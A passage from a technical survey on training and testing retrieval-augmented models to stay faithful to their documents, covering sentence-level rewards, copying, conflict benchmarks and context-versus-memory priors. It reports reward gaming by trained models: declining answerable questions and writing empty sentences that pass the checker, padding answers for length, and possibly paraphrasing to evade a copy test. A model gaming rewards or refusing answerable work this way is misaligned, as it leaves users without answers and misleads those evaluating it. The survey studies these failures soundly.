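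They also tried subtracting a penalty for copied words:

reward = share of supported sentences − λ × copied share

They set λ to the gap between the two support rates in the model's own answers to the training questions, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B, so copying brings no net gain on average. The copied share fell to 11.8%, but the model declined 64.5% of the questions. Refusals copy nothing, and most of them evidently pass the checker, since they would need to average about 88 to produce the overall reward of 92.0 even if every other answer had scored 100. Across all the models and datasets in the study, 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part.

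The empty sentences and the refusals in the table probably overlap, because the checker can accept "The passages do not contain the answer" without comparing it to any passage. Either way, each penalty blocks one easy way to satisfy the checker and leaves the others open. A tester who tracked only the reward and the copied share would have judged the copy penalty a success.

### Crediting each self-written sentence

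Pham, Vu and colleagues call their alternative authored-sentence credit. It changes what earns a reward and what each reward is compared with:

1. **Copy test.** A program checks how many of a sentence's words lie in runs of five or more words from the passages. If at least half do, the sentence gets no credit.
2. **Emptiness test.** The support checker reads the question instead of the passages. If it accepts the sentence, the sentence gets no credit.
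3. **Support test.** The checker reads the passages and gives the probability p that they support the sentence. At 0.5 or below, the credit is 0. Above that, it is 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, which gives 0.26 for a probability of 0.6, 0.85 for 0.9 and 1 for certainty.
4. **Comparison.** The method pools the sentences from all sampled answers to the question and compares each sentence's credit with the rest, using the calculation that GRPO applies to whole answers. Every token in a sentence gets that sentence's advantage.

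To see the difference from ordinary GRPO, suppose someone asks when the lighthouse at Orrin Bay began operating and who its first keeper was. The harbour records give 1887, and the keepers' page reads, "Ada Moyle was the first keeper and lived at the station with her brother." The model writes two three-sentence answers, and the checker assigns a probability of 0.9 to each sentence that passes all three tests.

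| Answer | Sentence | Result | Credit | GRPO advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ada Moyle was the first keeper and lived at the station with her brother. | Copied | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| A | Orrin Bay has a lighthouse. | Empty | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| A | The light came into service in 1887. | Passes | 0.85 | +1 | +1 |
| B | It began operating in 1887. | Passes | 0.85 | −1 | +1 |
| B | Its first keeper, Ada Moyle, shared the station with her brother. | Passes | 0.85 | −1 | +1 |
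| B | The tower is 31 metres high. | Unsupported | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The passages support all of answer A and two thirds of answer B, so GRPO reinforces everything in A and suppresses everything in B, including B's two supported sentences. With sentence credit, only the three sentences that pass are reinforced. The one about Ada Moyle's brother barely passes, because five of its 11 words are a single copied run, "the station with her brother".

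This mix-up is common in real answers. Among the sampled sentences that GRPO would have made more or less likely, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of those that pass all three tests. Under the new method, a sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group. That advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit, and zero otherwise.

### Results on four models

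The researchers trained two Qwen and two Llama models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two datasets and three it had not trained on, for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Gemma-4-31B judged the self-written sentences, and a second checker counted the supported ones in each answer. Neither checker was used in training.

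Authored-sentence credit reduced the error rate of self-written sentences in all 20 combinations, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of them. The median reduction was 38%, and the median increase in supported self-written sentences per answer was 46%.

The table gives averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. The sentence reward compares sentences in the same way but uses only a yes-or-no support test.

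| Training | Error rate, self-written | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copied | Words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97 | 4.9% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83 | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29 | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 92 | 11.8% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 109 | 0.2% |

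The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate because the model mostly declines to answer, so the error rate is only informative alongside the amount of supported writing. On the other three models, the sentence reward had a slightly lower average error rate than authored-sentence credit, but it led to more copying and fewer supported self-written sentences. The new method's advantage is that it reduces errors while the model keeps writing.

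Human annotators also checked the result without the judge. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, a set of Reddit users' requests for simple explanations, they read one random self-written sentence from Llama-3.1-8B's answer before training and one from its answer after training. The share of unsupported sentences fell by about a quarter, from 33.2% to 24.8%. For the same model and dataset, the error rate measured by the judge fell by 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The human check confirms that the model improved, but the gain may be smaller than the judge's results suggest.

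The trained models made fewer errors, but their answers were not clearly better overall. Two LLM judges comparing whole answers rated the trained models about equal to the originals, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Human annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original's in 12, a margin that could be due to chance. None of the other three methods beat the original models with either LLM judge.

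### What each part contributes

The researchers retrained Qwen3.5-9B with one part of the method changed at a time. The figures are again averages over the five datasets.

| Version | Error rate | Supported self-written sentences | Copied | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| Without the copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| Without the emptiness test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
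| Whole-answer advantage | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Yes-or-no credit for support | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |

Without the copy test, copying rose above the original model's 28.1%, but the error rate fell slightly, perhaps because the model copied the material it was most likely to get wrong. Removing the emptiness test had the largest effect on ExpertQA, a set the model had not trained on, where the error rate rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Comparing whole answers instead of sentences produced the most supported writing but also more errors. Most of the altered versions were trained only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

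### Limits of authored-sentence credit

The copy test only compares words, so a close paraphrase counts as self-written. A model could learn to change just enough words to pass, though these models showed little sign of doing so. The share of their self-written sentences that were just below the copying threshold fell from 11.3% before training to 9.2% after, and it fell in 17 of the 20 combinations. Larger models might be better at passing the test this way, but the study tested none above 9 billion parameters.

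Refusals are a more immediate problem. The method rewards supported statements and gives no reward to a refusal that the checker finds empty or unsupported, so the trained models rarely decline to answer. They should decline when the passages lack the answer, as they did for 85.4% of the original models' refusals. The trained models answered most of the questions that the originals had rightly declined. In 181 such cases, the LLM judge usually preferred the refusal, and the trained models' win rate was 32.3%. Pham, Vu and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals.

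None of the three tests checks whether a sentence helps to answer the question. When asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the trained Qwen3.5-4B model gave the relevant tax rules in three supported sentences, then added a fourth about whether jackpot winners can take cash or annual payments. The fourth sentence passes all three tests, and a model trained this way has some incentive to keep adding others like it.

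The tests also don't show whether a sentence came from the documents or from memory. A long copied sentence is actually better evidence that the model used the passage, unless the model memorized that text in training.

### The case for copying

Long and colleagues argue that a model can introduce errors whenever it rewrites a passage, while a copied sentence serves as its own evidence. They measure copying in two ways. Coverage is the share of the answer's words that belong to copied fragments. Density gives more weight to long fragments:

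density = sum of (fragment length)² / answer length

A 20-word answer with copied fragments of eight and four words has a coverage of 12/20 = 0.6 and a density of (64 + 16)/20 = 4. If the 12 copied words formed a single fragment, coverage would stay the same, but density would rise to 7.2.

They began by observing that, among the six models whose answers make up the question-answering part of RAGTruth, those that copied more had fewer unsupported passages. The reward formula predicts this even if all six are equally unreliable when writing in their own words, so the pattern alone doesn't show that copying makes the rest of an answer more faithful.

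Long and colleagues then wrote three kinds of prompts. The first has the model select relevant sentences and put them in order, the second also lets it add short transitions, and the third has a writer and a reviewer revise the answer until it copies enough. With DeepSeek-V3, the average score from two support checkers was 74.6 for ordinary answers with citations, 91.0 for ordered sentences and 88.9 for revised answers. These scores were bound to rise because support checkers favour copied text. Compared with the ordinary answers, the ordered sentences were less fluent and the revised answers were more fluent.

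Their stronger evidence comes from training three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on preference pairs in which the better answer copied heavily. They created the pairs from 365 questions with passages. The main tests were multiple choice, so copied wording earned no credit. On unaltered passages, average accuracy rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. On FaithEval, whose passages contain deliberately false statements, the trained Llama-3-8B chose the passage's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the strongest rival method.

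That comparison favors the copying method, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval, though not the ones in the test. The rival was trained on another dataset, ConFiQA, where it scored five to eight points higher with the same base model. The preference pairs also taught more than copying, because the researchers had added the correct answer to the end of the preferred response and wrong answers to other copied responses. Without these added answers, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Leaving out the heavily copied responses also lowered accuracy, so copying seems to help a model learn to rely on its passages.

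The benefit depends on the source having something suitable to copy. On PubMedQA questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer, the training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.8% to 84.6%. Where the experts had first disagreed, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. Long and colleagues suggest that the abstracts for these disputed questions may have no sentence that settles the answer. They also warn that a model trained to copy will repeat errors and bias in its sources.

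### When to quote and when to rewrite

Copying can make an answer less useful to readers. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people rate answers from four commercial search engines. Bing Chat had the highest share of citations that fully supported their statements, at 89.5%, and the lowest usefulness rating, 4.34 out of 5. YouChat had the lowest share, 63.6%, and the highest rating, 4.62. The correlation between the two measures was −0.96, but it comes from only four systems with similar usefulness ratings. Systems whose wording was closer to their sources also tended to have more accurate citations.

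In one of their examples, Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, and it copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. The citations were accurate, but the answer was about the wrong subject.

Quotation is a good choice when the exact wording matters and one passage from a trustworthy source contains the answer, as with a contract clause or the dose on a drug label. The plain share of supported sentences is probably not enough as a reward for such uses, although Pham, Vu and colleagues say it already works. In their own results, plain GRPO lost more than a third of the reference answers. A system that quotes would also need a reward for answering the question.

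Sentences the model writes itself are better than copied ones for explaining something to a layperson or combining several sources. For the Billy Giles question, a model can copy a sentence for each of the three hops, but it has to write the conclusion itself. Authored-sentence credit suits this kind of answer, as long as another part of the reward covers relevance and refusals.

An answer can also explain in the model's own words and quote the evidence beside each claim. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes FullCite, a method in which the model follows each claim with the name of a document and a word-for-word excerpt that supports it. One version restricts the model's choice of words while it writes the excerpt, so the excerpt must match the document. A training reward for this format could apply the copy test only to the claims and use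 a support checker to compare each claim with its excerpt.

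## Testing answers when the documents conflict with model memory

When the documents and the model's memory agree, a tester can't tell from the answer which one the model used. In a conflict test, the tester first asks the question without documents to find out what the model remembers, then asks it again with documents edited to contradict that memory.

Suppose a model answers closed-book that the lighthouse at Orrin Bay began operating in 1887. The tester could edit the harbour records in three ways:

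| Edited context | Response that tests usually count as faithful | What the answer "1887" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The records give 1892 | "1892" | The model kept to its memory |
| The records give no date | The model declines to answer | The model filled the gap from memory |
| One record gives 1887 and another gives 1892 | The model reports the conflict | The model picked one date, perhaps because it remembered it |

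A single closed-book answer may be a guess, so *Task Matters* counts an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it for several wordings of the question and rejects the alternative.

The result also depends on how the tester edits the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other. In the 2021 study, researchers replaced a name in a passage with another, and models still answered from memory in 47% of cases. In the 2024 study, the context was a fluent text supporting the false answer, and models followed it in 96% of cases. The more convincing context probably explains much of the gap, but the two studies also tested models from different generations.

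### FaithEval

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, built a test of about 4,900 questions with three kinds of context:

- **Unanswerable (2,400 questions).** GPT-4o rewrote a passage so that it no longer supported the answer. One passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled or used transit in 2015, but the question asks which group was larger in 2009.
- **Inconsistent (1,500 questions).** GPT-4o wrote a second version of a passage that supports a different answer, and the model receives both versions. In one pair, the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* has two different names.
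- **Counterfactual (1,000 questions).** GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs in support of a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question from school science.

The question in one counterfactual item is why a tree branch floats on water. It floats because wood is buoyant, but the passage attributes this to magnetism and describes centuries of observations and the methods of early Scandinavian shipbuilders. The model receives the original answer options and an instruction to use only the information in the context. It scores 1 for choosing magnetism and 0 for choosing buoyancy.

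A second model checked that each new context supported the intended answer and no other. Three crowd workers then judged each inconsistent item, and a majority vote decided whether to keep it. Workers also checked the unanswerable items, with over 98% agreement. For the counterfactual items, a program checked only that the words of the intended answer appeared in the passage. This check is weak, but people gave the intended answer to 95% of a sample.

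The table shows results for six of the 18 models. The first two columns give the percentage of responses that contained the required word, "unknown" or "conflict".

| Model (2024) | Unanswerable | Inconsistent | Counterfactual, rank among 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 94.4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 93.2 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6 | 24.9 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9 | 56.3 | 15 |
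| Phi-3-medium | 7.4 | 4.0 | 9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6.3 | 2.6 | 1 |

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage, but when given a counterfactual passage, it followed the passage only 47.5% of the time. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, followed counterfactual passages more often than any other model, yet it hardly ever reported that an answer was missing or that two passages disagreed. It seems to have accepted whatever its context contained, which an average score over the three tasks would hide.

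Some of the low scores reflect how the models phrased their refusals. Phi-3-medium's score on unanswerable contexts rose from 7.4% to 25.3% when Ming and colleagues accepted other ways of declining. But their list of accepted words includes "not", so the answer "Carpooling, not transit" to the Dallas question would also count as declining.

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Training can raise the counterfactual score considerably, as Long and colleagues showed with their copying method. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model for legal and other professional work, still uses FaithEval but leaves out the counterfactual part.

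### Placeholders instead of facts

A tester can also keep changing the answer, so that no single remembered answer is right every time. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, do this with placeholders:

1. They collected 16,033 facts about things with Wikipedia entries. Each fact links a thing to a value, such as a piece of music to the date of a performance.
2. For each question, they removed the value that the answer depends on. A language model wrote a document about the subject with a placeholder where the value had been.
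3. They prepared about four replacement values of the same type for each question, for example four dates.
4. In a test, a program fills the placeholder with three of these values in turn. The model answers each version, and its score is the average of the three results.

The model also receives up to nine distractor documents. Some cover unrelated subjects, some cover similar ones, and some give a general rule that conflicts with the specific case in the question.

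One question asks when Mozart performed the "Turkish March". In one version, the correct document gives November 9, 1786, while a distractor describes Bobby McFerrin performing the same piece on October 7, 1783. GPT-4o gave McFerrin's date. If it answered correctly in the other two versions, which use different dates, it would score 2/3. Qwen2.5 models were right on some versions and wrong on others for about 30% of questions, so a test with only one value per question would misjudge many items.

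The benchmark has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese items in three groups. These are the English ones:

| Task | Items | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 816 | Find the right fact among distractors | The date of Mozart's performance |
| Combination | 2,042 | Collect facts from several documents | The shape of eucalyptus leaves, when one document describes lance-shaped leaves and another oval ones |
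| Reasoning | 1,029 | Draw a conclusion that no document states | The cost of borrowing books at Harvard, when the document gives the fee for Ivy League universities |

GPT-4o gave only one of the two leaf shapes, so it failed the combination item. Items with placeholders can still depend on the model's memory. In the Harvard item, for example, the tester invented the fee, so it can't be in the model's memory, but the model still has to draw on memory for the fact that Harvard belongs to the Ivy League.

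A program scores the answers by looking for the required keywords. The table gives English results for models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Filtering | Combination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 84.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.2 | 82.1 | 76.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning first | 90.6 | 78.3 | 70.0 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 88.4 | 76.3 | 68.7 | 76.8 |
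| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 83.2 | 58.9 | 61.5 | 64.7 |

Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-8B's score by 12 points, mostly by improving its results on the combination task. Model size mattered less for filtering, partly because of how answers were scored. GPT-4 models sometimes shortened a full date to the month and year and lost the point, even though the date came from the right document.

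Anyone quoting PRGB scores should check the version, because some scores changed between the results Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) first released and the published version. GPT-4.1's English reasoning score rose from 35.4 to 68.0, and GPT-4o's overall score rose by ten points. The results for other companies' models stayed the same.

### Conflicts that take several steps

A multi-hop question can conflict with memory at any hop. If an edited passage moves Billy Giles's death from Belfast to Paris, a model that accepts the change must still work out, possibly from memory, that the currency there is the euro. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes models as faltering when they have to combine a changed premise with remembered facts in this way.

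Documents can also contradict each other indirectly. One might state that a man died in Belfast, another that he died in a certain hospital, and a third that this hospital is in Dublin. More than half of the items in *MAGIC* (2025) contain these multi-hop conflicts. Models were slightly better at detecting conflicts when they already knew the relevant facts, so even a test of disagreement between documents depends somewhat on the model's memory.

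*ReCon* (November 2026) builds its conflicts from HotpotQA. If a model answers a question correctly without documents, it receives documents that contradict each other. If it answers incorrectly, it receives documents that consistently support the right answer. In the second case, following the documents also corrects the model's mistake, so the test doesn't reward repeating a falsehood.

The most detailed recent scores come from Pham and Tran, whose questions are answered by following a path of linked Wikidata facts to its end. Their test, GRACE, is unrelated to the GRACE set of labelled reasoning steps. They pair each question with four contexts: one with the right facts, one with a necessary fact missing, one with a wrong answer in place of the right one, and one with both answers. Since the question stays the same, any change in the score comes from the context.

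Unlike FaithEval, this test scores answers against the real world, so it penalizes a model for following a wrong document. The score is again the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B as the answering model, the results were:

| Method | Right context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that follow the context or let the model choose | 64 to 72 | −57 to −74 |
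| Astute RAG, which starts from memory | 40 | −8 |
| GenRead, which relies on memory | 1 | −2 |

None of these methods did well on both kinds of context. The model's memory was not a reliable alternative, since its closed-book answers were right 43.4% of the time and wrong 44.6%.

### What conflict tests miss

A model may be more likely to discount an absurd context, so such a context can be a poor guide to how the model treats ordinary errors. *Task Matters* compared plausible and implausible contradictions. For example, if a model answers from memory that boulders from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible passage might attribute them to a dance party.

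When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. When they told it to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it was 89.2% accurate with agreeing passages, 71.8% with implausible ones and only 33.7% with plausible ones. A model that rejects implausible claims may therefore still repeat plausible errors. FaithEval's counterfactual items also make it easier for a model to answer from memory, because the true answer remains among the options.

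Refusals are also hard to score. A model that always answered "unknown" would get 100% on FaithEval's unanswerable questions. Telling a model to report missing or conflicting information can also cause unnecessary refusals. On the original contexts, adding the "conflict" instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. Reports should therefore give refusal scores alongside accuracy on the original contexts. On counterfactual questions, however, a refusal counts as a failure, even if the model declined because it noticed that the passage was false.

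The counterfactual score counts following a false document as success. For example, *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and counts strict adherence to the false premise as the correct response. A high score shows that a model respects its context, but the same model might also repeat a false claim planted on a web page. The result is more useful if testers separately report how often the model gives the document's answer, its remembered answer, some other answer or a refusal.

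The scoring rule matters even more when it becomes a training reward. Suppose edited passages give the euro as Northern Ireland's currency, and the reward is 1 for the document's answer and 0 otherwise. If two of four rollouts answer "euro" and two answer "pound sterling" from memory, their GRPO advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. This reward shows whether an answer came from the document or from memory, which exact match on unedited passages could not do. But it also trains the model to abandon a correct answer from memory when a document contradicts it.

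### Whether a system should always follow its documents

One argument for strict faithfulness is that it gives people control over the answers. Readers can check an answer against the documents, and a document's owner can correct it by correcting the document. They lose this control if the model sometimes contradicts its documents, which may happen because the model's own information is out of date. A clerk who asks what notice period a contract specifies needs the period in that contract, however unusual it is.

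In a well-known failure from May 2024, on the other hand, a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham and Tran point out that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. The model probably had enough general knowledge to reject both.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, argue for what they call situated faithfulness. A model should weigh its confidence in the context against its confidence in its own knowledge, with the aim of answering correctly whether or not the context is right. They test each question once with a correct context and once with an incorrect one, and average the two accuracies:

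situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true contexts + accuracy with false contexts) / 2

If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly closed-book, its accuracy with a false context can't normally exceed 60%, since that context doesn't help it. The highest possible score is then (100 + 60) / 2 = 80%. A model that perfectly follows every document gets (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%.

One study tested two kinds of method for choosing between a document and the model's memory. In the first, the model reasons about which source to believe. In the second, a fixed rule chooses based on confidence scores, for instance by using the remembered answer if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold. Reasoning worked better for GPT-4o, scoring 24.2 points higher than simply adding the context to the prompt, while the fixed rule worked better for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The false contexts included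 real mistakes from Reddit posts as well as text that a model had altered, which makes the test more realistic than one with only artificial errors.

The formula gives true and false contexts equal weight, which favours models that are more inclined to reject their documents. In an invented example, a strict system is right for 100% of true contexts and 0% of false ones, while a weighing system is right for 90% and 50%. The weighing system has a situated faithfulness of 70%, against 50% for the strict one. But if 95% of the contexts in use are true, the strict system is right 95% of the time and the weighing system only 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88%. The weighing system is right more often only if more than one context in six is false.

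### Choosing with a prior

Pham and Tran argued in October 2026 that neither policy can always be best. If only the share of right contexts changes, the score of any fixed policy changes linearly with it, as in the example above. The strict system scores higher when at least five in six contexts are right, and the weighing system scores higher below that. A system that knows the share can use whichever policy is better.

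Their formula applies when the context and memory give different answers:

log odds that the context is right rather than memory = log prior odds + log strength of the evidence

The prior odds describe how often the documents are right, relative to the model's memory, when the two conflict. The evidence is anything about the particular question that makes one source more credible. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0, the system should answer only when its best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right.

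Suppose a document dates the lighthouse to 1878, but the model's memory gives 1887. The model's memory is correct for 60% of such dates. In an archive, 95% of documents give the right date, while in a tourist forum only 50% do. For simplicity, assume that errors in the document and in the model's memory are independent and never produce the same wrong date.

In the archive, the context is right and memory wrong in 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of all cases. Memory is right and the context wrong in 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%, and both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. The two sources therefore disagree in 43% of cases, and the context is right in 88% (38/43) of those. For the forum, the same calculation gives 29%.

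Now suppose the model gives 1887 in all six closed-book attempts. Say it is this consistent for 80% of the dates it remembers correctly and 20% of those it gets wrong. The evidence then favours memory by four to one.

| | Archive | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| 1878 is right, before the six attempts | 88% | 29% |
| 1887 is right, before the six attempts | 7% | 43% |
| 1878 is right, after the six attempts | 73% | 12.5% |
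| 1887 is right, after the six attempts | 23% | 75% |
| Best final response | "1878" | "1887" |

The best response differs even though the conflict and the evidence are identical. Without the six attempts, the system should decline to answer in the forum, because neither date is more than 50% likely to be right.

The size of the disagreement between the context and the model's memory can't replace a prior about which is right. AdaCAD gives the context more influence when it changes the model's word probabilities more, but that change can be equally large whether the context or the memory is wrong. Among 267 cases where Llama-3.1-8B knew the answer but the context was wrong, AdaCAD answered wrongly 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary model, and it turned refusals into wrong answers.

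The system that Pham and Tran built collects evidence about the model's memory and lets the user set the share of right contexts. Its selector, the classifier that rates the candidate answers, then adjusts its estimates for those that come from the context:

new log odds = old log odds + log odds of the user's share − log odds of the share in training

The selector was trained on data in which 25% of contexts were correct, and it adjusts its estimates when the user sets a different share. For example, if it estimates a 50% chance that an answer from the context is correct, setting the share to 50% raises that estimate to 75%. In the paper's own test with Qwen, the system beat the best fixed method by 21 to 26 points when between 10% and 50% of contexts were correct. The advantage disappeared as the share of correct contexts approached 100%, where following the documents is already the best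 policy.

Results on other tests were less favourable. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain deliberate errors, the system with Llama scored −29.1. That was 11.1 points better than the ordinary model but worse than GenRead's −9.5. GenRead ignored the documents and declined 62% of the questions, which works well when most documents are wrong. On the unaltered documents, GenRead was 53.9 points behind the system. The system was also badly calibrated on ClashEval. Its confidence averaged 49%, but only 18% of its answers were right.

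On questions about housing law, the system with Qwen scored 2.0 and the ordinary model scored 11.4. The model's own answers to these questions were wrong 60% of the time, and weighing memory against the documents helps little when the memory is poor.

An operator could estimate the prior by checking a random sample of questions. If 190 of 200 contexts give the right answer, the estimate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%. In the archive example, the system would still choose 1878 even if the prior were 91%. An average can hide differences between sources, so the harbour records and the tourist leaflets should have separate estimates. An average also gives little protection against someone who plants false documents about one subject.

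Sometimes a system can give both the document's answer and its own, as in "The leaflet gives 1878, but I remember 1887." The reader can then check the first date in the leaflet and treat the second as unverified. However, word-matching rules don't handle answers with two dates well.

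## Measuring how much an answer depends on its documents

The simplest measure of how much a model uses its documents comes from testing it twice, once with documents and once closed-book:

accuracy gain = accuracy with documents − closed-book accuracy

Tan and colleagues report this gain for their final 30-billion-parameter model, which they trained with a method called CTRL-RAG, and for a Qwen3 model of the same size as released:

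| Model | With documents | Closed-book | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-RAG model | 0.838 | 0.279 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-30B as released | 0.720 | 0.291 | 0.429 |

The two models answer about the same number of questions from memory, so the difference in gain comes almost entirely from how well they answer with documents. During reinforcement learning, the CTRL-RAG model's gain rose by about six points while its closed-book accuracy stayed roughly level, so it seems to have become better at using documents without becoming worse at answering from memory.

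The gap between the two models is less certain. Tan and colleagues list the released model's scores on each of the six question sets, and these average 75.4% instead of 72.0%, which would raise its gain to 46.3 points. The CTRL-RAG model had also reached about 78% with documents before reinforcement learning, so part of its lead may come from fine-tuning on example answers.

Subtracting the scores also hides what happened on individual questions. If a model answers 28 of 100 questions correctly closed-book and 84 with documents, the documents may have corrected 56 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 66 and spoiled 10. When the model gets a question right both times, the difference in scores doesn't show whether it read the answer in the documents or remembered it.

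A model that answers more questions correctly from memory also has less room to improve when given documents. If it is right 80% of the time without documents, it can gain at most 20 points, even if it takes every answer from them. Dividing each model's gain by its largest possible gain gives about 78% for the CTRL-RAG model and 60% for the released one. This makes models with different memories easier to compare, but it is still an average over a whole test, while a training reward has to be calculated for each answer.

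### Removing one document at a time

CTRL-RAG's reward compares an answer's probability given all the documents with its probability when one of them is missing. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the question, the documents and the tokens before it. The answer's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer.

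1. The model writes an answer with all the documents in its context, and a program records the log-likelihood.
2. The program removes one supporting document and has the model score the same answer again, without writing a new one. It repeats this for each supporting document.
3. It subtracts the lowest of these values from the value with all documents. Tan and colleagues call the difference the evidential contribution.
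4. If the difference is 1 or less, the reward is 0. Otherwise the program divides it by the square root of the answer's length in tokens.

Above the threshold, the reward is:

reward = (log-likelihood with all documents − lowest log-likelihood with one removed) / √tokens

Take the HotpotQA question about the Mother Love Bone singer's former band, whose answer is Malfunkshun. Suppose a model writes an answer of 36 tokens with these invented log-likelihoods:

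| Context | Answer from the documents | Same answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | −12 | −12 |
| Without the *Return to Olympus* paragraph | −30 | −12.6 |
| Without the Mother Love Bone paragraph | −20 | −12.3 |
| Evidential contribution | 18 | 0.6 |
| Reward | 18 / √36 = 3 | 0 |

The *Return to Olympus* paragraph names Malfunkshun. Including it makes the first answer about 66 million (e¹⁸) times as probable, an average factor of 1.65 per token. The second model learned so much about the singer's career in training that removing either paragraph barely changes the probability of its answer. Exact match and a support checker would score the two answers equally because their words are identical.

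Tan and colleagues set the threshold at 1 after a preliminary analysis. More than 95% of the responses scoring below 1 contained no discernible information from the supporting documents. This is a good reason not to reward low scores, but it doesn't show that the model drew its high-scoring answers from the documents.

The reward uses the lowest value because that identifies the document the answer depends on most. But the formula gives the same reward of 3 to an answer that depends only on the *Return to Olympus* paragraph and would be just as probable without the other one, so a high reward is not evidence that the model connected both paragraphs. Averaging the two reduced values would give (−12 + 25) / 6, or about 2.2, in the first case and less for the one-paragraph answer. In practice, the choice hardly mattered for the 30-billion-parameter model, which averaged 82.3 over all test sets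 when the reward used the lowest value and 82.2 when it used the mean of the values.

### Correcting for length and wrong answers

Without division by length, a model can raise its reward by writing more. In tests by Tan and colleagues, answers became long and repetitive until they regularly hit the length limit. Dividing by the number of tokens stopped this but slowed learning, and answer length did not change. When they divided by the square root of that number, answers grew at first and then settled at a stable length.

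Dividing the total contribution by the square root of the token count rewards useful length but penalizes padding. If each token contributes 0.5, a 36-token answer receives a reward of 18 / 6 = 3, and a 144-token answer receives 72 / 12 = 6. If the extra 108 tokens contribute nothing, the longer answer receives only 18 / 12 = 1.5. In general, a small addition raises the reward only if its tokens contribute, on average, more than half the answer's current average per token.

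Repeating a fact contributes little because the first mention makes the second easy to predict, even without the document. Tan and colleagues found that this was true of repeated document numbers and attributed it to dividing by the square root. That seems mistaken, because the division affects every token in an answer equally.

The likelihood reward can also favour a wrong answer that depends heavily on a document. Tan and colleagues therefore rescale the likelihood rewards within each group of answers, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and multiply the result by answer match:

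combined reward = rescaled likelihood reward × answer match

Here is an invented group for the same question:

| Answer | Likelihood reward | Rescaled | Answer match | Product | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malfunkshun", from the documents | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.51 |
| The same, with a rambling explanation | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| "Malfunkshun", from memory | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.90 |
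| "Return to Olympus", from a misread document | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |

Rewarding answer match alone would reinforce the memory answer as much as the first answer. Multiplying the two scores discourages the memory answer as strongly as the wrong one. Adding the scores with equal weights would discourage the memory answer less than the wrong one, with advantages of −0.70 and −1.13 respectively.

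Tan and colleagues preferred the product to the sum, but their evidence for it is weak. The product averaged 83.1 over all test sets, and the sum averaged 82.9. The sum did better on all three multi-hop sets and on PRGB, which replaces facts with placeholders. The product's largest advantage was on PubMedQA.

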